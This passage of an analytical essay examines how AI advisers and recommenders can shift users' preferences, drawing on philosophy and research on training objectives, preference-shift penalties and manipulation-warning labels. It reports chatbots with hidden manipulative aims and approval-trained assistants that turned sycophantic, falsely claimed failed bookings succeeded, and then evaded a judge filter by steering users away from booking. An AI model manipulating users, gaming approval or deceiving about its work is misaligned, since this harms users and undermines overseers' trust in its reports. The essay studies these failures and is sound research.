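A person would also welcome some changes that she had no part in or couldn't stop once they began. One critic compares such a change to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A defender of the account concedes that it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out, but would rather lose some good changes than let anyone act on a guess about what people would want if they were wiser.

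That caution is reasonable, but people also choose to give up the freedom to change course. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) discusses an experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. These people had already decided to limit their phone use and wanted to make it harder to change their minds each evening. So the account gives a strong reason to be suspicious of a change, but it doesn't completely define a legitimate one.

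### Wanting to want something

Brown's own subject is authenticity. He builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. For Brown, being authentic requires at least acting on desires that one endorses on reflection and understanding oneself well enough to know which those are. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and who wishes she had the courage to paint, is not acting on desires she endorses.

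Brown argues that feeds work against people's second-order desires by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour. Twelve seconds of viewing count the same whether someone wants more such videos or considers them a waste of time.

Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The recommendations led her to consider the question but didn't settle it. Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. In an example Brown invents, Farah, a progressive Muslim living in London, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts back contact with her relatives, although the system was responding mostly to her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users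 can control and that explain their choices, but he admits that too much control could prevent discoveries like House's.

By this standard, the coach is close to ideal, because he helps a man act on a desire the man endorses. The flattering assistant satisfies the woman's wish for comfort but gives her a false picture of herself. The walking assistant also helps the man with high blood pressure if he wants to be someone who walks, whichever true facts it uses. The jazz feed is harder to judge, because the woman may have had no view on whether she wanted to like jazz.

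The weakness of this view is that an adviser can also change second-order desires. Brown accepts that people partly construct these desires, often in conversation with others. Alice ended up wanting the burger and no longer minding that she wanted it. Her desires fit together better than before, so someone judging only by that fit would count the soothing as a success. To object, one has to ask how she lost the wish to eat well, and therefore whether she took part in the change.

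### Would the influence survive disclosure?

A simpler test is to imagine telling the person everything about the influence, and to ask whether it would still work and whether she would accept it. The two answers can differ. The baby adverts still affected the marketing expert, who understood them completely but never accepted them. Or suppose the man with the coach asks for generous praise even in bad weeks. He has agreed to the arrangement, but the praise would stop working if the coach told him each time a compliment was undeserved.

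Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured how much influence remains after disclosure. They had 488 people in the US ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the manipulative replies, and they could click to see which phrase was manipulative and which hidden aim it might serve.

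On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without disclosure and 3.3 points with it. Participants who saw the labels also thought much worse of the chatbot's ethics and intentions. They were less inclined to follow its advice, but that difference was smaller.

Most of the influence in this experiment therefore seems to have depended on concealment. But the notice contained a judgement as well as information, because it used the word "manipulative". No group saw the same warnings about an honest chatbot, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from general distrust. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when people resisted, so the labels may have worked partly by making people resist, which made the chatbot gentler.

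The labels also drew on unusually good information, because the interface had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to find the tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with human judges, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. Someone without access to the system would therefore struggle to provide this kind of disclosure.

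Disclosure had much less effect in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where the labels identified the sponsored books but not the sentences that were steering people. So whether an influence still works after disclosure seems to depend heavily on what the disclosure covers.

Neither experiment shows what people would accept, but Yang and colleagues' study of tailored explanations does. In the reoffending task, most participants objected to the tailoring, although it hadn't measurably changed how often they agreed with the AI. People evidently care about how an adviser treats them even when that treatment doesn't change their decision.

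It also matters when people are asked. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users in advance how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and that a platform could ask again later whether users approve of how they have changed. But the later answer may itself result from the influence, as Alice's would. In the jazz feed example, disclosure after a year would come too late to test much, because the woman would still love jazz after learning why she had seen so much of it.

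### The case that divides the tests

Most of the tests lead to similar conclusions about the coach, and also about the flattering assistant. The coach's client chose the goal, knows the methods and can end the arrangement. Only the pressure account, taken alone, counts clearly against the coaching. The flattering assistant discourages reflection and gives the woman a false picture of herself, and its praise would probably stop working if the assistant explained that praise gets high ratings. The main doubt is whether to call this manipulation or use a word that doesn't imply intent. Whether the jazz feed respects the woman's decision process is a matter of degree, and depends mostly on how easily she could have noticed the change and stopped it.

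The accounts disagree about the walking assistant. Everything it told the man was true, he had asked for advice, and walking is good for him. On Noggle's version of the trickery account, it did nothing wrong unless it frightened him unduly. On Brown's view, it helped him, provided he wanted to be someone who walks. Its influence would probably survive disclosure too, though he might ask to see the other seventeen facts. Yet by Klenk's definition, it manipulated him, because it would have used a worse reason if that had worked better. By Susser and colleagues' definition, it manipulated him if it chose the facts to exploit a weakness.

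The disagreement is about whether respect depends on what an adviser says or on how it decides what to say. A good doctor might have mentioned the same three facts because they were the most important ones. If only the content matters, the doctor and the assistant treated the man equally well. But suppose he also has a bad knee, and one of the other seventeen facts is that swimming would suit him better. The doctor would tell him this, but an assistant that chooses facts to get him walking would leave it out. He couldn't tell from the three true sentences he received which sort of adviser he had.

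## Whose preferences should judge an adviser that can change them?

We could judge an adviser by whether its advice left the person better off, rather than by how it chose its words, but advice can change the standards she would use to answer, as the assistant's soothing changed Alice's. If we ask Alice afterwards, we rely on approval that the assistant produced. Using her earlier standards would rule out a lot of good influence, because people are often right to change their minds. For example, a boy who hates reading would give a low mark to any tutor who set out to make him love it.

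### Wanting what one can get

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, a preference someone has adjusted to fit what she can get. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster uses the example against the utilitarian view that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so the view would give us no guidance. Satisfying an adapted preference also doesn't seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

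An adviser can satisfy people by changing what they want. For example, if an assistant can't find a tenant the garden flat she wants, it can convince her that gardens are a chore. Kanwal and Tran point out that defining alignment as only satisfying the preferences people express doesn't distinguish systems that respect those preferences from systems that shape them.

Not every adaptive preference is suspect, though. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming hasn't fooled herself. Some people, such as Stoics and Buddhists, also train themselves to want less, unlike the fox, who changed his mind without knowing why. So we can't dismiss the later Alice just because her preferences now suit her assistant.

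### A promise against one's later self

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes a strong case for the earlier self. A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist (passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises*, 2016). If she takes this literally, the middle-aged man who wants his land back isn't the man she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it.

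Alice's first instruction, to refuse her any unhealthy food she asked for later, was much like this promise. But Parfit's example is persuasive partly because of the young man's ideals. Suppose he had been a miser who made his wife promise to stop him from ever giving anything away, and had grown generous with age. Many people would want her to break that promise, so an earlier self doesn't seem to have authority merely because it came first. *Parfit and the Russians*, a 1989 reply in the journal *Analysis*, also argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit allows.

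### Changes that people can't preview

The nobleman knew how he might change, but the philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in changes that people can't picture beforehand. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she couldn't have learned without having that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

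Sebo and Paul (2021) write in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that transformative experiences limit our ability to make informed, rational and authentic plans. This weakens the obvious safeguard of asking people in advance whether they agree to a change. For example, someone can agree to let an assistant help her become more religious without being able to imagine what she will care about afterwards.

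Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul's response that living authentically partly involves discovering what one's choices are like to live with. Even choices that bring hardship reveal something. That may be a good reason to emigrate or have a child, but it is little help in judging an adviser, because Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, would also discover something by becoming one.

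### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) takes this to mean that the person would be glad of the nudge afterwards if she had plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no biases or limits to her reasoning. Nobody can put a real person in this position, so whoever designs the nudge has to work out what she would say.

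The test works well when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first, because most customers already wanted to be healthy. It is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as a bias. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a worker pays £140 a month into a pension and would pay £200 if someone nudged him. He prefers £140 because he cares very little about his retired self. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether caring so little is irrational. If it is, the imagined judge won't share that attitude and may welcome the nudge. If it isn't, the judge will object.

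A deeper problem arises when a nudge changes the preferences of the person judging it. Pettigrew imagines himself without children and slightly preferring to stay that way. He knows that if he adopted a child, he would love the child and prefer being a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad afterwards, so the nudge would pass if judged by his later preferences. Yet the government would have pushed him towards a goal he didn't have, knowing that he would acquire it later.

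Pettigrew credits this objection to Paul and to Sunstein himself. Paul and Sunstein (2025) say in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard is indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choices either way. The standard also becomes circular for an adviser trained on approval. If the adviser can influence which of several contented people someone becomes, it can meet the standard by producing a person who approves of it.

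Asking the person both before and after would protect Alice, since her earlier self would object to the soothing, but it isn't always enough. Pettigrew describes a second would-be parent who, before adopting, values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will be much less happy with his life, and will value being a parent at 12 and being childless at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, so he would approve of the nudge each time. But the nudge would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12, and Pettigrew thinks nudging him would be wrong.

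### Averaging over one's selves

Pettigrew's solution, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. When she makes a decision, she should take a weighted average of how much each self values each outcome. A nudge is legitimate if these averages favour it both before and after the nudge.

Suppose the second man gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter. Life as a parent then scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for staying childless, so the nudge would not be legitimate. But the man who slightly preferred to stay childless now values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, and as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, life as a parent scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, more than the 12 for staying childless. Pettigrew originally used almost the same case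 as an objection to Thaler and Sunstein, but accepts that nudging this man would be legitimate.

The results depend on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks people must normally give every self some weight, except for selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. They may also owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to the future selves whom the decision will affect most. Beyond that they can choose, and many give less weight to a future self in whom they see little of themselves. If someone has never set any weights, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it. Otherwise the government could shape its citizens' goals, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same worry may apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life, and this could include a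 company whose assistant that person consults every day.

Averaging is also vulnerable to an adviser that can change how strongly the later self approves. In the adoption example, the nudge passes when judged before the decision if the future parent values parenthood at more than 24. An adviser that could make him enthusiastic enough would pass under any weights that gave his future self some say. The exception for abhorrent values would stop an assistant from turning people into murderers but not from turning them into fanatical customers.

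### Eight ways to score an adviser

Carroll and colleagues ask the same question about training objectives, which have to specify whose standards decide what each step is worth. They compare eight possibilities in their model of people whose standards can change, and list the best policy under each. The table gives their results for Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until the system shows him one.

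| Objective | How to score a policy | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Value each step by the standards he holds at that step, and add up the values | Expose him every time, if there are at least three steps |
| Final | Value every step by the standards he holds at the end, and add up the values | Expose him every time |
| Initial | Value every step by the standards he held at the start, and add up the values | Do nothing if he started with his original outlook; expose him every time if he started as a conspiracy theorist |
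| Natural-shift | Value each step by the standards he might have held by then had the system done nothing, weighted by their probability, and add up the values | Do nothing |
| Constrained | Score as in real-time, but allow only policies that leave his standards to develop as they would have without the system | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Value only the present step, by his present standards | Do nothing while he has his original outlook; expose him once he is a conspiracy theorist |
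| Privileged | Value every step by one set of standards that the designer considers correct, and add up the values | Do nothing if the designer picks his original standards; expose him if the designer picks the conspiracy theorist's |
| Every-standard | Allow only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing by every set of standards he could come to hold; among these, pick one that no other beats by some standard without losing by another | Do nothing |

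The final objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because Bob's earlier preferences don't count. Over ten steps, exposing him scores 10 × 100 = 1,000 and doing nothing scores 100.

The real-time objective can also favour influencing a person who would rather be left alone, both before and after her preferences change. In another of the paper's examples, a person values a step of inaction at 5 and a step of influence at 0. After the system influences her, she values them at 25 and 20. Once she has changed, influencing her scores 20 a step, compared with 5 for leaving her as she was, so the best policy under this objective influences her at every step except the last. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect her judgement when all her possible selves agree.

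The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right standards, but it doesn't help with picking them. One candidate is what a person would want if she were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats this as a partial solution. This standard works for someone with mistaken beliefs, but informed preferences can change too. The nobleman might be as well informed at fifty as he was at twenty and still want his land back. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people whose moral preferences shifted over time, argues that which preferences an AI should follow depends on why the preferences shifted. If someone was still working out what she thought, the AI should follow her later answers. If she had stopped considering all the information, it should perhaps ignore them.

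### The writer's curse

A system can gain by changing people's standards even under the initial objective, which ignores every later change in those standards and so looks like the safest way to prevent one. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example they adapt from Parfit and call the "writer's curse".

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life and value each step of it at −10.

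Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step is a month and that ambitious Derek values a month as a poet at 10 and any other month at 0. By these initial standards, a year of poetry is worth 120, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep pushing. His standards change, and he is miserable by the new ones, but neither fact affects the score. The system makes him a poet because that gets him what he originally wanted, and the change in what he wants is a side effect.

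Under the real-time objective, which counts Derek's unhappiness, the assistant would leave him alone. Under the natural-shift objective it would not, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Under the final objective, the best policy is to push him into poetry until the last step and then stop, so that he regains his old outlook in time to look back on his life as a poet with approval.

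People may disagree about whether Derek's assistant wronged him. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and some people would be grateful to a friend who held them to such an ambition. The mathematical point holds either way. An adviser that serves only a person's initial preferences sometimes has to change those preferences, and the result can be arbitrarily bad by the person's new ones.

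### Lock-in

Judging an adviser by a person's initial standards can also stop that person from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term from discussions of how advanced AI might lock in the values of whole societies. They apply it to a single person whom a system unnaturally keeps to one set of standards.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy under the initial objective is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, to draw him back to them regardless of what he now wants. Retraining the system on new feedback might not help, because the system would have kept Bob a conspiracy theorist and his feedback would reflect that. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought could keep encouraging those patterns,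 even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Another example uses *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. A human player enjoys delivering finished soups and is indifferent to adding onions to the pot, but doing either task makes her enjoy it more. A robot partner that maximises reward by her initial tastes does better if it stops her from adding even one onion, including when the onion would help the team, because she might start to like adding them. With the real-time objective, the robot does better if it keeps plates away from her until she gives up and handles onions instead. She then comes to enjoy adding onions, and since each soup needs three onions and only one plate, she has more to enjoy.

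The nobleman asked to have his preferences locked in and knew what he was guarding against, whereas Bob made no such request. An assistant could therefore honour some requests like Alice's without treating everyone's first recorded preferences as permanent.

### Influence or inaction

Only the constrained and every-standard objectives leave both Bob and Derek alone without a designer having to choose the right standards. But they would also stop Diana's AI trainer from nudging her to exercise. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under the constrained objective. Its restriction covers beliefs as well as tastes, so an assistant that followed it strictly couldn't correct a misconception unless the person would have corrected it anyway.

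The every-standard objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows some influence. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The objective therefore permits an adviser to encourage either career. It doesn't determine which one, so a company that earned a fee from cookery schools could steer Taylor towards cooking without violating it.

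Agreement among all of a person's selves may not be enough either. Pettigrew's second would-be parent prefers parenthood before and after adopting, so nudging him into a life he values at 12 would satisfy the every-standard objective. Carroll and colleagues have a similar case, which they admit is somewhat implausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and rates his situation at −1. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, but is so anxious and disappointed that he rates his situation at −5. Frightening him is the best policy under the every-standard objective because it beats doing nothing by each of his possible standards. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

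"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that each of the eight objectives it compares either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

### How much the examples prove

Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives in a few small examples. They call the examples proofs that failures exist, and one failure is enough to show that an objective isn't right everywhere. The examples are not an impossibility theorem, so they don't rule out a better ninth objective.

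Carroll and colleagues come closest to a general proof with an argument that relies on Bob's and Diana's cases having identical numbers. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to expose Bob, no formula that uses only those numbers gets both right. The reasoning is valid, but a formula could use more information, such as what people think about being changed, which the model has no direct way to record. Diana might have asked her trainer to ignore her excuses, while Bob might have said that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Adding that information would probably distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but it wouldn't settle Alice's case or the nobleman's, because their earlier and later selves disagree about the change itself.

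The claim that cautious objectives lead to inaction is less secure, because it depends on which actions are available. Bob's system can only show him a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Suppose it could also show him a cookery video that left his original outlook unchanged, and that the original Bob valued this at 20 and the conspiracy theorist at −90. The original Bob values doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy theorist values it at −100, so both would prefer the cookery video, and the every-standard objective would favour it. A real video site has millions of videos, and there might be some that every version of Bob would prefer to nothing.

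But real people could come to hold far more than two sets of standards, and each set gets a veto, even one that someone could acquire only through manipulation. If an assistant offered Bob a course on judging evidence, the conspiracy theorist he might have become could block it. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in practice, and Carroll and colleagues say that tests in realistic settings with human data are still needed. They also assume that the system knows exactly what every possible self would want. They rightly argue that this strengthens their case, since Bob's selves would still disagree even if the system had perfect knowledge.

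### Helping without a theory

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of how best to treat someone whose preferences change. Teachers give pupils interests they didn't ask for, and friends talk each other out of bad resolutions and into good ones. AI assistants might make similarly acceptable trade-offs. The researchers compare the problem to voting. Mathematicians have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one would want, but countries still hold elections.

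This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers must find the perfect objective before they build anything, but it is less reassuring about systems trained hard to get a high score. A friend who wants Alice to be content is unlikely to spend a year talking her out of her diet, because he is also tactful, gets tired of the subject and worries about her health. If training rewards an assistant only for her contentment, these things don't hold it back. Human helpers can go wrong in the same way, as when parents push a daughter into medicine and later point to how much she loves it, but she probably also has an aunt or a teacher who remembers that she wanted to paint.

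## Can an adviser be built that informs without steering?

The comparison of eight objectives assumed a system that knows what every possible version of a person would want. Developers only have records of what people clicked and rated, and have to guess the rest. They can change what a system is scored on, which examples it learns from, or what users see during a conversation. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly on simulated people.

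### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that a company forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. They train a program on records of what users saw and chose. The program estimates each user's current preferences from her history, and the researchers judge the estimate by how well it predicts her next choice. The program then simulates the new recommender's effect. The recommender offers a list, the program predicts what the user would pick, adds that to her history and updates its estimate of her preferences, and the cycle repeats.

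The company then has to decide which forecast changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, and penalise a recommender for departing from them, rather than trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change, which they call very crude. Another is how a user's preferences would develop if she saw randomly chosen items, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

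Suppose months on a feed have made a viewer fond of angry political videos, and she now values one at 8. She would have valued it at 1 when she joined, and at 2 if she had spent those months watching random videos instead. An ordinary recommender is scored only on her current value of 8. The penalised version is scored on the sum of all three values, so the angry video scores 11, while a cookery video she would value at 6 in all three cases scores 18.

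Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so the researchers tested this on simulated users. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing, and all of them started near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near two other bearings, which made them easier to satisfy. Their preferences drifted towards whatever was convenient given what they expected to see, a rule the researchers took from an economic theory. The table gives average totals for four recommenders.

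| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users into one small region of the circle. It got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also cut engagement by about 30%, to less than the simplest recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

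Those figures come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users worked. When the program had to learn this from records, it still correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score at 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36.

This is early work, and the test favoured the penalised recommender. It did well on the same measure that its training rewarded, and the researchers set up the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate people. The forecasts also depend on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Real people's tastes can change because they learn something about the world, which the simulated users never did. Nobody can list every harmless way for preferences to change, so the penalty also falls on good changes left off the list.

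### Taking changed preferences out of the score

A system penalized for changing people can still gain from doing so if it brings in enough engagement. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that gain altogether. They focus on what they call "delicate" things, such as political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Few people would trust a developer to specify which political beliefs a system should encourage, so Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the system nothing to gain from changing them.

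The idea is easiest to see in a diagram with three nodes, where an arrow means that one thing affects another:

advice → approval

advice → preference → approval

Advice can win approval directly, because it is good by the standards a person already has. It can also win approval by changing her standards. In a diagram like this, a system can have an incentive to control her preferences only if a path runs from its decision, through her preferences, to its score. A path-specific objective cuts that path for scoring purposes. It gives each piece of advice the approval it would get from the person as she would have been after some default advice:

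score(advice) = approval(advice, her preferences after the default advice)

In the diet example, suppose Alice's original standards lead her to rate plain advice 6 and soothing advice 5. But soothing advice relaxes her standards, and she then rates it 9. Ordinary training therefore favours soothing advice, by 9 to 6. If the default advice would have left her standards unchanged, the path-specific score for soothing advice is 5, so plain advice scores higher.

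Suppose the original Alice enjoys reassurance and would rate the soothing advice 7. That advice then scores highest even under the path-specific objective, and her standards still relax, although the assistant gains nothing from changing them. Derek's assistant could push him into poetry for the same reason.

Farquhar and colleagues recognise that such side effects remain. Their method is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves under many competing influences. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because X's algorithm shifted people's political priorities, possibly just by showing them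 popular posts. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open problem, and that several related methods depend on it as an unstated assumption.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Both proposals need someone to specify how a person would have developed without the system's influence, and that choice can determine which behaviour is selected. In Alice's case, a developer might use the assistant's current behaviour as the default. If the assistant already soothes her, soothing is scored by her relaxed standards and gets 9 again, so the method rewards the influence it was meant to remove.

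Experiments can't fully settle the matter either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can identify path-specific effects over a single step, but not over longer periods. To measure the longer effects, a researcher would need Alice to hear weeks of soothing advice and then rate it by the standards of an Alice who had never heard it. Random assignment can't provide this, because each person either hears the advice or doesn't. The developer has to fill the gap with a model of how people change, and the accuracy of the score depends on that model.

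A random feed isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If most uploads are celebrity gossip, users' "natural" preferences are the ones they would form by seeing mostly gossip. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random items also shifted users' preferences, moving them away from the region where the other recommenders drove them. The researchers' ideal was a user who could see everything on offer and fully control how her preferences developed. Because no such user exists, they used random items instead.

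Random advice makes even less sense as a comparison for a chat assistant. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that an educational program might be compared with a human tutor. That seems reasonable for algebra, but it is harder to find a suitable human comparison for an assistant that the same person asks about her marriage, her health and her job.

As people come to rely on AI advisers, it gets harder to define what they would have preferred without them. A student who has used an assistant since she was twelve might otherwise have asked a friend, who would have asked an assistant. In a world with no assistants at all, her teachers and classmates would also have been different. She would have different preferences in each case, and there is no reason to treat either as the true baseline. A company can still randomly assign users to two versions of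 its product and measure which changes their preferences more, but this comparison misses any influence the two versions share.

### Better training data

Developers can also keep the objective unchanged and try to stop a system from learning bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested two common ways of doing this on assistants they had trained on simulated approval.

They first mixed standard safety examples, which mark some replies as good and others as bad, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the assistants' scores on tests for sycophancy and toxic language. In the therapy setting, a developer who checked only those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking while the assistant went on encouraging vulnerable users.

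The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but none of the versions was clearly best, and combining them didn't add their benefits together.

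In the booking setting, the judge stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking. This avoided the low ratings that came with admitting an error, and the judge didn't filter it out. Users would soon have discovered the false claims, but they might never notice that the assistant had steered them away from booking.

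The judge often failed to recognise subtle harm in the booking and advice settings, but that explains only part of the problem. In the therapy and political settings it removed most of the bad conversations, yet the assistants still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. If users reward a slightly indulgent reply more than a sensible one, training on the permitted examples still pushes the assistant towards indulgence.

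A judge can also help detect harm after training, but it has to read conversations like those in which the assistant learned the behaviour, and usually only the developer has these.

People approve of some harmful advice because the harm comes later, so another option is to ask for ratings later. This should help with the people who sent a partner a message that Claude had written and regretted it straight away, since they could report that regret in a rating the next day. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this in their proposal, which they call reflective endorsement. They would judge a whole course of interaction by the person's preferences at the end, or possibly by her views at several points during it. A late rating works only if the person has seen the consequences and her standards haven't changed.

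### Labels in the conversation

Training may not remove the steering, so some researchers try to help users resist it. Smith and colleagues developed a system called DISARM, which adds labels to a manipulative chatbot. The labels cut the average shift in people's beliefs by 78%.

Smith and colleagues tried an early version of the labels on 12 people, who hardly used a side panel listing every tactic and hidden aim detected so far. They preferred small tags beneath the replies, which they could open for an explanation. The final design interrupts the user once and then lets her decide when to look.

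The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from users in the labelled group. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% disputed what the chatbot had said, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who more often went along with the chatbot tended to move further towards its aim, though they may have been easier to persuade. So the labels seem to have protected people mostly by changing how they took the advice, rather than by making them confront the chatbot.

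This creates a risk that Smith and colleagues call a "protective honeypot". A user who sees warnings may assume that the interface is controlling the danger and keep talking when she would do better to leave. They suggest offering a clear way out as well as a warning. Their experiment couldn't test a way out, because participants had to send at least seven messages. It also couldn't show which part of the interface produced the effect, or whether people would start to ignore the tags after a month.

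The labels may also reduce trust in honest advisers. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden aim, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. Belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell more in the labelled group than in the other group.

The larger obstacle is that DISARM depends on the chatbot's own plan, and an assistant that learned to steer people because doing so won approval may not have one. The assistant trained by Williams and colleagues nearly always justified its harmful advice in its written reasoning, so an interface that displayed that reasoning would have reassured the people it was supposed to warn.

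### Asking first and showing the other side

An adviser could instead ask people what they think before advising them, and give the case against whatever it recommends. The man with high blood pressure would then hear about swimming as well as walking.

An adviser would have to offer the other side without being asked, because users rarely ask for it. In the DISARM experiment, only 5.5% of messages asked for a balanced view or another perspective, and about 1% asked for sources or proof, even though these users had been told that the chatbot could be manipulative.

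There is a little evidence that offering several perspectives makes a difference. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a neutral assistant that did this left people keener to confide in friends and family than a sycophantic one did. But most people given a choice preferred the sycophantic one, so training a balanced adviser on user approval could easily make it less balanced.

The case for asking first is more speculative. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, naming a provisional donation before getting advice may have protected people from the adviser's influence. But everyone who received advice named a donation first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made a difference.

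Questions also influence people. "What do you want to say to him?" leaves more room for an answer than "Do you want to sound hurt or angry?" An adviser that asks open questions probably steers less than one that offers two options. But open questions take more work to answer, and someone who comes to an assistant at midnight may want the two options.

### Can users steer the system back?

People already try to train their feeds, for instance by skipping a video they would enjoy to avoid being shown more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this benefits the user. In its model, a person decides deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. The system's objective is to keep her there as long as possible, and it learns what kind of user she is from what she accepts and refuses.

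One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She also loves a certain singer, whose songs distract her but keep her listening for longer. Many other users want the singer, so the system plays those songs by default. To get calm music, she has to refuse songs she would have enjoyed.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. Refusing the singer once costs her 8, and each calm recommendation she gets afterwards gains her 2. She needs four of these to break even, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead, counting the present one. In general, her horizon has to exceed

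r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

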